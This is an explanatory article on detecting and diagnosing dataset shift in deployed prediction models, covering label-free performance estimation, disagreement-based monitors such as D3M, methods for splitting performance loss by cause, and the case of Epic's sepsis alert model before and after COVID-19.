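Suppose a hospital's model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. If the reference data are 80% younger and 20% older, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If the mix then shifts to 40% younger and 60% older, younger patients get a weight of 0.5 (0.40/0.80) and older ones a weight of 3 (0.60/0.20), and the estimated error rate rises to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. The hospital can compute this as soon as it notices the new mix. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls features like age "prediction error modifiers". A shift in a feature unrelated to the model's errors doesn't change the estimate, so the method can also identify harmless shifts.

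When there are many features, counting by group isn't feasible, but a domain classifier can estimate the weights w(x). The estimate for each case is the classifier's odds that the case is new, adjusted for the sizes of the two sets.

The new estimate is less precise because, with 1,000 reference cases, it depends mostly on the 200 older patients. Its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, twice that of the original 8% estimate. Rarer groups get larger weights and make the estimate even noisier.

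The method also depends on P(y|x) staying the same. If the error rate among older patients has risen from 20% to 35%, the true overall rate is 23%, but the estimate remains 14% because every label in the calculation predates the rise. If the age mix had not changed, the estimate would stay at 8% while the true rate was 11%.

A new group causes a different failure. Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward, and the mix becomes 40% younger adults, 40% older adults and 20% children. The reference data contain no children, so P_ref(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. The adults contribute 2 + 8 = 10 percentage points of error. The children could add anything from 0 to 20, so the overall error rate is between 10% and 30%. Software that drops the children and rescales the rest would report 12.5%. Oda's monitor instead returns "incomparable" when old and new data barely overlap,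 a sign that the team needs to collect new data.

When its assumption holds, importance weighting can be very accurate. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) simulated a change in the users of a music streaming service whose model predicts who will cancel. Importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, to within 0.01 on average, while an estimate that assumed no change was off by 0.12. When a data fault caused the shift, however, importance weighting was less accurate than assuming no change.

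Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a confidence threshold so that the share of reference cases above it equals the model's known accuracy on those cases. If the model is 90% accurate, 90% of reference cases exceed the threshold. If only 80% of new cases do, they estimate an accuracy of 80%. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and other benchmarks. But a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that shift amplifies the biases in a model's outputs, and they use a second, general-purpose model as a check.

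Any claim about performance without labels requires an assumption. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) repeats this point and reviews several assumptions, including that class proportions stay close to their old values. A hospital that reports an estimated error rate should therefore state the assumption next to the number.

### D3M: using disagreement between models

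Importance weighting estimates how often the model is wrong. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims only to raise an alarm when a shift is harmful and not otherwise. The method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), checks whether other models that fit the old data equally well would give different answers on the new data.

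The nursing home patients show why this might work. A straight line and a curve both fit the risks of patients aged 40 to 60, but at 80 the line gives 8% and the curve 20%. If the hospital sends an alert at 10%, the two models disagree about every 80-year-old. They would agree about a sudden influx of 50-year-olds, which is also a shift but a harmless one.

Training many rival models would take a lot of computation, so D3M gets them from a single network. The network's last layer is Bayesian, meaning it has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed set of values. Each draw from that distribution gives a slightly different model. The method has three stages.

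1. **Train.** Fit the network to labelled data. The deployed model's prediction is the class with the highest average probability over the draws.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a random batch of m held-out reference cases, without their labels. Draw K alternative sets of predictions, and for each one compute the share of cases on which it disagrees with the deployed model. Record the largest share, φ. Repeat with many batches to learn how φ varies on familiar data.
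3. **Deploy.** Compute φ in the same way for m new cases, and raise an alarm if it reaches the top α of the recorded values.

If the data haven't changed, the false-alarm rate for each batch is about α. After calibration, the monitor no longer needs the training data, which is useful if privacy rules prevent the hospital from keeping patients' records on the device that runs the model.

### What the guarantees cover

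The theory covers an idealised two-class version of D3M that searches all models of a given type that do well on the old data. The theory assumes that the rule linking features to labels stays the same. Under pure concept shift the inputs don't change, so neither does the disagreement, and D3M is no more likely to detect the new treatment than any other label-free test.

For shifts that cause no extra disagreement, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term of order exp(−nε₀² + d), where n is the number of training cases, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and ε₀ is a safety margin on the training error. This term becomes small only once n exceeds d/ε₀². For a linear model with 50 features and a margin of 0.05, that threshold is roughly 20,000 cases. For a large neural network, it is usually far more than the number of cases available.

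For harmful shifts, the number of new cases needed grows in proportion to 1/(ξ − 2ε_f)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement and ε_f is the deployed model's original error rate. For a model with a 10% error rate, the formula is therefore informative only if disagreement rises by more than 20 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M can fail no matter how many cases it has. If the deployed model is poorly trained and the rival models already disagree with it as much on old data as on new, D3M detects harm about as rarely as it raises false alarms. This is less likely with a more accurate model.

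The argument that D3M ignores harmless shifts has a gap. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift deteriorating if some rival model that fits the old data disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old. They show that any real rise in error meets this definition when the labelling rule is fixed. To show the converse, they require the disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how much the shift can change the probability of any event and ε is the model's error. But a disagreement between two models is an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, which is too little for any real shift to meet the condition. The guarantee therefore covers shifts that leave disagreement unchanged, which is a narrower class than shifts that do no harm. If the deployed model happened to learn the right curve for elderly patients, rival models that fit a straight line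 would still disagree with it and could set off a false alarm.

### How well D3M performs

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model actually got worse: heart disease records from different hospitals, photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, and slides of lymph node tissue from different hospitals. With α at 10% and batches of 50 new cases, the methods detected the decline at these rates.

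| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Output test | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |

Detectron is an older disagreement method that trains new models during monitoring and needs the original training data. It beat D3M on two of the three datasets, so D3M's main advantage is convenience. Both methods were much more consistent across datasets than the tests that compare distributions, but D3M's results varied a lot between runs. On the heart disease records the standard deviation was 33 percentage points, and with batches of 20 the average detection rate was only 25%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and say D3M needs careful tuning.

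Every shift in this table was harmful, so it can't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. The evidence for that comes from a model that used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018, and its performance hardly fell in the following years. D3M raised few alarms over that period, while the other methods raised more. In a second experiment, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on older ones. Its performance fell, and all the methods detected the change. These results are encouraging, but they include only one naturally occurring harmless shift, in one dataset.

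### Does input shift predict worse performance?

The simple tests may not be enough, because input shift does not always worsen predictions. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), on chest X-rays, explains why. A shift can be statistically detectable without affecting anything the classifier uses, and it can affect what the classifier uses without worsening the measure that matters. Conversely, a model's outputs may stay nearly stable while its calibration or its accuracy for a subgroup declines.

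*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared three monitors of a model that estimates how a signal changes between transmitter and receiver. All three had a 5% false-alarm rate in the reference condition. In the table, a window is harmful if the model's squared error during that period was at least 1.5 times its normal level, and benign if it was at most 1.2 times that level.

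| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |
| Drift in the network's internal activity | 58% | 34% |
| Drift in the inputs | 38% | 31% |

The input monitor was barely more likely to raise an alarm when the model was failing than when it was working well. It raised alarms in 43% of windows in one benign condition, but in only 13% in one severely harmful condition. The 82% result may not carry over to hospitals, because wireless systems offer unusual ways to estimate error, but the weakness of the input monitor probably does.

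Leest and colleagues also describe the correlation between drift measures and lost performance in practice as weak. In the mental-health simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, an alarm on the largest change among 22 features occasionally went off before any drift had begun and didn't track the drift afterwards, while precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's performance was a poor proxy for data drift in X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged.

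In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025), Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They used 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. They trained separate models for each year to predict death in hospital from patients' characteristics and their diagnosis and procedure codes, then tested each model on all 12 years. They also measured how much the data differed from year to year, and grouped the years once by the similarity of the data and once by how the models performed.

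Both groupings split the years in two at almost the same point, around the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes. Models generally did better on years from their own coding period. A Fisher exact test of the match between the groupings gave a p-value of 0.02 or 0.03 for most performance measures. The share of patients who died was stable, so Fernández-Narro and colleagues ruled out prior probability shift and attributed the break to covariate and concept shift.

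The result is good evidence that this coding change altered both the data and the models' performance, but weak evidence that input shift predicts performance in general. The Fisher test treats the 12 years as independent observations, but neighbouring years resemble each other, and the pattern comes from one event. Any two series that each changed once, at about the same time, would give a similar p-value. The analysis was also retrospective, and the year of admission may be off by one in either direction because the database disguises dates, though the conclusions held when the researchers repeated the work with three-year groups. A study of a single change also can't show how often an alarm would be false.

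Input monitoring can still be useful even if many of the shifts it flags turn out to be harmless, as long as someone checks the alarms before acting on them. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitor detected shifts due to demographics, hospital type, admission source and laboratory tests without using labels. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

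### Buying a few labels

That check usually requires some labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a domain classifier most confidently classifies as new and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This requires few labels, but the model may do worse on these cases than on the new data as a whole because they are the most unusual.

Requesting labels only after an input alarm misses pure concept shift, which, as described above, never triggers the alarm. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, therefore ask an expert for labels at a rate that rises when the inputs look unusual but never falls below a minimum. They compared this policy with requesting labels on a fixed schedule and requesting them only after an alarm, using eight data streams, including spam, weather records and images of faces in which masks gradually appeared. Overall, their policy gave the most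 accurate running estimate of performance for a given number of labels. Requesting labels only after an alarm often beat the fixed schedule but was sometimes much worse. The policy's formal guarantee requires the data to change gradually, because occasional labels cannot ensure that a sudden change is detected at once.

Experts can supply a label early only if the answer already exists, as when an investigator examines a suspicious payment. They cannot yet say whether a patient will return to hospital within the next 30 days. For such outcomes, waiting for labels delays detection by the same amount. In Oda's simulations, the monitor detected a change in P(y|x) after 1,300 cases when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. Detecting covariate shift, which needs no labels, took the same time in all three simulations.

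## How can developers tell what changed?

Developers can't tell from an alarm alone what caused it. Suppose the share of the hospital's patients recorded as having a fast heart rate falls from 20% to 10%. Fewer patients may really have one, or the software that looks up heart rates may be failing for half of all patients and entering "normal" each time. For every 1,000 patients, the two explanations compare as follows.

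| | Fewer fast heart rates | Half the lookups fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as fast | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded as normal | 900 | 900 |
| Intensive care patients the model predicts | 75 | 75 |
| Patients who need intensive care | 75 | 100 |

The recorded features and the predictions are the same in both columns, so no test on them could distinguish the explanations. The model is still right in the first case, but in the second it gives 100 patients with a fast heart rate a score of 5% when their risk is 30%, and the hospital needs to fix the lookup. Retraining would be a poor substitute because the new model would learn a risk of 7.8% for everyone recorded as normal, which would be wrong again once someone fixed the software.

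### Real changes and recording faults

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest and colleagues, October 2026) is based on this distinction. It separates the process that generates the true features and outcomes, P(x, y), from the process that records the features, P(x\*|x), where x\* is what the model receives. In its music streaming example, users who listen less have lower recorded activity and are more likely to leave, or churn. Recorded activity also falls if a table join fails and the database, unable to match users to their listening records, fills in zeros. But those users are no more likely to leave than before.

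Existing methods for estimating performance without new labels assume one cause or the other, and each is right in one column of the table. Importance weighting assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same risk as before, so at the hospital it would forecast 75 intensive care patients. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and carries over the old label. It assumes that the features changed but the outcomes didn't, so it would forecast 100.

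Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each estimate of the churn model's F1 score was from the true score, on average over 30 runs.

| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both causes were present, neither method did better than assuming that nothing had changed. That assumption did well probably because the two causes moved the score in opposite directions and partly cancelled each other out.

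Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on old data whose labels are known:

1. Record how each feature was produced, for instance whether the join succeeded, how old the stored data were and which version of the code ran. Compare these records between the old and new periods.
2. Recreate any fault in the old data. If age is missing for 60% of new users, delete it for a random 60% of old users and fill the gaps as the live system does.
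3. Reweight the old users to match the new ones, using only features that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered data and score it against the old labels.

To find out how much a repair would help, the team repeats the calculation with one fault removed and takes the difference. If the hospital's team found from a log that half the lookups had failed, they would change half the old heart rates to "normal". The model would then predict 75 intensive care patients where the old labels show 100, and the team would have diagnosed the problem correctly.

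Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets and on records of subscriptions, trip durations and loans, adding six kinds of faults. When values were missing in the 12 datasets, the method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting, 0.048 for assuming no change and 0.122 for optimal transport. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better F1 estimate than the method did.

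In another example, a churn model had five overlapping faults over 12 weeks, and labels arrived 37 days late. In week 6 a join was failing for many users, but repairing it would have gained little, and a wrong payment code mattered more. In week 9 the most valuable repair was to correct the units of money. The method identified this, but a version that ignored the change in users estimated that the repair would do slight harm. By week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score. The size of a fault is therefore a poor guide to whether to fix it first.

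The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled for reasons the study didn't establish. Reweighting can't reproduce a change in how users with the same features behave. In the main experiments, the method was also given information about which faults were present, which a real team would have to discover. When four faults occurred at once and this information covered only some of them, the method's estimates were less accurate but still useful. It has not yet been tested on a live system.

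### Testing each distribution separately

Once some new outcomes are known, a team can test which distributions have changed. In *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) present DetectShift, which tests P(x, y), P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) separately. It measures each change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over new cases of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. This is zero if the two distributions match. The five values satisfy

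KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y),

which follows from the two ways of splitting the joint distribution. The exact values for three of the hospital's changes are:

| Change | Total | P(x) | P(y given x) | P(y) | P(x given y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac unit | 0.1046 | 0.1046 | 0 | 0.0122 | 0.0924 |
| Epidemic | 0.0444 | 0.0059 | 0.0385 | 0.0444 | 0 |
| New treatment | 0.0186 | 0 | 0.0186 | 0.0167 | 0.0019 |

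The zeros show that the cardiac unit is a case of covariate shift and the epidemic is a case of prior shift. The treatment is a case of concept shift, but its last value is so close to zero that it would look like prior shift in a small sample. The hospital would need about 1,600 patients with known outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the change in P(x|y). The mistake would matter little in this case, because a correction for prior shift would give patients with a fast heart rate a risk of 17%, and the true figure is 15%.

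The exact divergences are unknown in practice, so DetectShift estimates them from the probabilities given by trained domain classifiers. It gets the two conditional values by subtraction. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, it shuffles the labels "old" and "new", as the MMD test does, but for P(x|y) it shuffles them only within each class. For P(y|x), it instead fits a model of the outcome, draws artificial outcomes from it for the new cases, and checks whether the real outcomes look different.

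Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that only the test of P(x) works without new labels. The test of P(y|x) has the weakest guarantee, although a change in P(y|x) is the hardest kind to find in any other way. The other tests keep false alarms at the chosen rate (for P(x|y), provided the labels are discrete), but this one can exceed it if the fitted outcome model is poor.

In simulations, DetectShift was about as good as specialised tests at finding changes in P(x) and P(y), and clearly better at finding changes in the conditional distributions. In an experiment with two collections of handwritten digits, images from the second collection replaced up to half of the first. DetectShift found changes in P(x) and P(x|y) but no clear change in P(y) or P(y|x). This pattern suggests covariate shift, and reweighting the training images from the first collection to correct for it improved the classifier.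 However, the test sets had only about 310 images each, so DetectShift could have missed a small change in P(y|x).

### Splitting a fall in performance

A large shift may do no harm, so other methods start from the loss of performance and attribute part of it to changes in the inputs and part to changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the earlier example, the overall error rate rose 15 percentage points, from 8% to 23%. The share of older patients rose from 20% to 60%, and their error rate rose from 20% to 35%, while the error rate for younger patients stayed at 5%.

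The share of the 15-point rise in error that is due to the new mix of patients depends on which change is calculated first. With the old error rates, the new mix adds 6 points, which leaves 9 for the changed relation between inputs and outcomes. With the old mix, the changed relation adds only 3 points, which leaves 12 for the mix. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because each change increases the effect of the other.

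| How the rise is divided | Due to inputs | Due to the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first | 6 | 9 |
| Change the relation first | 12 | 3 |
| Average of the two orders | 9 | 6 |
| Compare on a shared mix of patients | 9.6 | 5.4 |

A team could attribute 60% of the damage to concept shift using one method and, just as reasonably, 20% using another. A team that reports such a figure should therefore say which method it used.

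The average in the third row is a Shapley value, calculated with a rule from game theory for dividing a total among interacting causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses this rule and assumes that developers know the true causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. In a synthetic test with the wrong graph, the method divided the effect of one change in P(y|x) between P(y) and P(x|y). Developers who disagree about whether heart rate causes the label could therefore get different diagnoses from the same data.

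The last row uses a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It compares the old and new relations on a mix of cases s(x) that gives most weight to cases common in both periods:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where p and q are the old and new distributions of the features. Here the shared mix is 64% younger and 36% older patients. The method needs labels from both periods, though fewer new ones than it would take to train a model. The periods must also overlap, so the method can't say whether risks have changed for a new group such as the children's ward.

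Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts whether people have a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia and was 70% accurate there, but 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(y|x). The cause was that the researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. The method did not identify education as the missing feature, but adding it to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, with no new training data from Maryland.

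Some methods don't directly measure how much of the performance loss comes from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* first checks whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the loss, then checks for covariate shift, and attributes the remainder to the model's own decay. But the remainder could also include the effects of a recording fault or a flaw in the earlier steps, so it is better to treat it as unexplained.

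Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, apply the same kind of split to subgroups. They test whether any sizeable subgroup has lost more than a set amount of performance, then look for a few features that could explain the loss. When a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital was moved from the academic hospital where it was trained to a safety-net hospital, its average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but in a subgroup containing 42% of patients it fell by 15.4%.

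The number of earlier emergency visits appeared to explain both the performance loss from changed inputs and the loss from a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Singh and colleagues therefore suspected that the feature's definition had changed. They found that the hospitals extracted it differently, which had looked like two kinds of dataset shift. After they corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

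The search for explanations keeps a feature as a candidate unless the data rule it out, and a small sample rules out very few. A long list of candidates may therefore just mean that the hospital has too few patients.

### Finding the date

It often helps to know when a change began. *dashi*, a free Python library by Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), divides health records into batches by date or by hospital, measures how much their distributions differ, and draws each batch as a point on a map, with similar batches close together. A sudden event shows up as a gap between two groups of months, and a seasonal pattern as a loop. The library can also draw the map for one class at a time, which shows changes in P(x|y).

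A second part of the library trains and tests models across batches, as the same researchers did with the Boston admissions. These are new models of a standard type, so the results show how well a pattern carries over from one period to another, but a change may affect the hospital's own model differently. The maps also compress many features into at most three dimensions and can hide a change that affects only a few of them. Still, staff can compare the date of a change with a list of software updates and new policies.

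### Policies, devices and coding rules

Developers may be unable to identify the cause of a shift even when they have complete data with every label. For example, the new treatment could halve the share of patients who go to intensive care at every heart rate, but so could a bed shortage that leads doctors to admit half as many patients from each group. P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) halves in both cases, so DetectShift and the decomposition methods would give the same results. The team has to know about the admission rule to tell the two cases apart. The hospital can safely lower its risk scores after the treatment, but after the bed shortage, lower scores would hide the fact that patients are as ill as before.

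Maia Polo and colleagues ran into the same limit with monthly credit records from Brazil. From February 2020, a larger share of the total shift came from P(y) and P(y|x), the distributions that involve late payment. The researchers suggest that banks' relief measures during the pandemic, such as longer payment periods, caused this. They describe the explanation as speculation, and nothing in the records could confirm it.

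*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that use context, which it defines as any information beyond a model's features, predictions and labels. In one example, an online shop sees a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have skewed the traffic temporarily, in which case the team can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people shop, which calls for retraining. Or a change in the database format may have corrupted the data, which calls for a repair. To tell which happened, an engineer needs error logs, the times of the last data updates, the marketing calendar and news of competitors.

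The review classifies each piece of context by the part of the system it describes, the kind of information it gives and the form in which people record it. Some of it can be a simple rule, such as that a user can't be active for more than 168 hours a week, so a higher figure must be an error. Much of the rest is in chat threads and engineers' private notes, where the person who receives the alarm may never find it. The review lists uses for this context but doesn't measure how much they speed up a diagnosis. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), another review, also lists inspecting logs and subgroups as work for people, and warns that detecting drift doesn't establish its cause.

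Experts can make the knowledge available by writing it down before an alarm. In *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) propose that experts describe events they expect and how each would change the features. For a campaign aimed at young people, an expert might predict an average customer age of 18, give or take a year. When the features drift, software calculates which description best fits the new data. In simulations, this worked better when the experts' estimates were accurate or when the experts admitted their uncertainty. The method can only identify events that someone has described, and it cannot distinguish between two events that have the same effect on the features.

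Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a diagram that links the outside world to each step of the data's path to the model. After an alarm, the team asks which subsystem the shift came from, then which component, and finally whether a known outside event could explain it. If recorded heart rates fell, the hospital would check the lookup software before concluding that its patients had changed. If no known outside event explains the shift, the result is "Cannot Determine". The cause may then be an undetected fault or an event missing from the diagram, and the team has to ask the people who collect the data. The method has not yet been evaluated, and it depends on how complete the diagram is.

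## What has happened to deployed models when their setting changed?

Hospital sepsis alerts are among the best-documented cases of deployed models used under new conditions, but even there the cause is uncertain. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff when the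 score reached 6.

### The shutdown in April 2020

The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt untenable. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alert counts matched those reports. They collected scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

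| Week, relative to each system's first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the missing patients probably would not have set off an alert. Losing them could not have increased the number of alerts, and even if none of the 3,500 would have had one, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores among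 the usual ones.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts can't show that the extra alerts were false. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. They point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

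Nurses detected the change here, although a simple count of alerts could have done so too. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, chance moves the daily share of patients with alerts by about 1 percentage point, so a jump from 9% to 15% would have stood out within a day. The count would not have shown whether the alerts were correct.

### What kind of shift was it?

Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, explained the "spurious alerting" in the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published in a medical journal. They attributed it to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which affect P(x), and added that the shift altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, which affects P(y|x).

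An invented example shows how the virus could have caused both. Suppose 100 patients have a fever and 30 of them have bacterial sepsis. Then 100 feverish COVID-19 patients arrive, 5 of whom have bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient's risk of having bacterial sepsis drops from 30% to 17.5%. Bacterial sepsis causes fever exactly as before, but far more of the patients without bacterial sepsis now have a fever.

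Sepsis causes the fever, so this is a Y→X problem in which P(x|y) has changed. The share of patients with bacterial sepsis probably changed too, which would put the case among the shifts that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve. The problem looks less hopeless if the model also receives each patient's COVID-19 test result. It could then score patients without the virus as before, and only infected patients would belong to a group absent from its training data.

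The answer also depends on what "sepsis" means. Many COVID-19 patients had an infection and failing organs. If the label covers organ damage from any infection, some of the alerts that the letter calls spurious were correct. If it covers only bacterial sepsis, which antibiotics can treat, those alerts were false. The alert counts don't include patient outcomes, so we can't use them to determine whether the alerts were correct.

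### Weak before the pandemic

Epic's sepsis model already performed badly at Michigan under normal conditions. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and set off alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. These figures imply that only about one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

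Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be meaningful to a health system or its patients. Under the 2012 definition, this counts as dataset shift, because the different labels make the two joint distributions differ. But the difference was there from the first day and didn't require any change in the hospital.

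Another weakness was that the model's features included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it was given only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. A warning that depends on the doctor's own suspicion comes too late to be of much use, even when the data are stable.

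Differences between hospitals probably contributed too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. This may reflect a shift between Epic's training hospitals and the others, or such patients may be harder to assess.

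These studies do not show how much of the gap came from the label, the features or the patients, but the 2018 and 2019 results rule out the pandemic as the main cause of the model's weakness. COVID-19 made an already inaccurate alert fire much more often. A monitor at Michigan that checked only for a decline could have missed the problem, but a fixed minimum, such as an AUROC of 0.75, would have caught it.

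### The second version

According to the 2021 letter, the committee decommissioned the model, but the shutdown was not permanent. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that Michigan and three other health systems used the original model for live alerts until they replaced it with a second version. Michigan's data on the second version begin on 11 November 2024.

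Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Because the label changed, this was a redesign rather than a retraining. Each hospital can also tune the model on its own records.

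Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters. At each site they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

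The original model ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and precision from 7% to 14%. The comparison slightly favours the new version because each site had tuned it and it was sending the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to identify a suspected infection. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely.

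The 60% is a share of the sepsis cases the study included, not of all sepsis, as the last row of the table shows. The new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the criteria before then. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. False alerts are also still common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

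Results elsewhere depend heavily on how evaluators define sepsis and which predictions they include. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Boston. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind American hospital quality reports and 0.85 for the one used in public health surveillance. The Sepsis-3 figure fell to 0.75 when they included only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the new version's accuracy may therefore still come from clinicians' suspicions.

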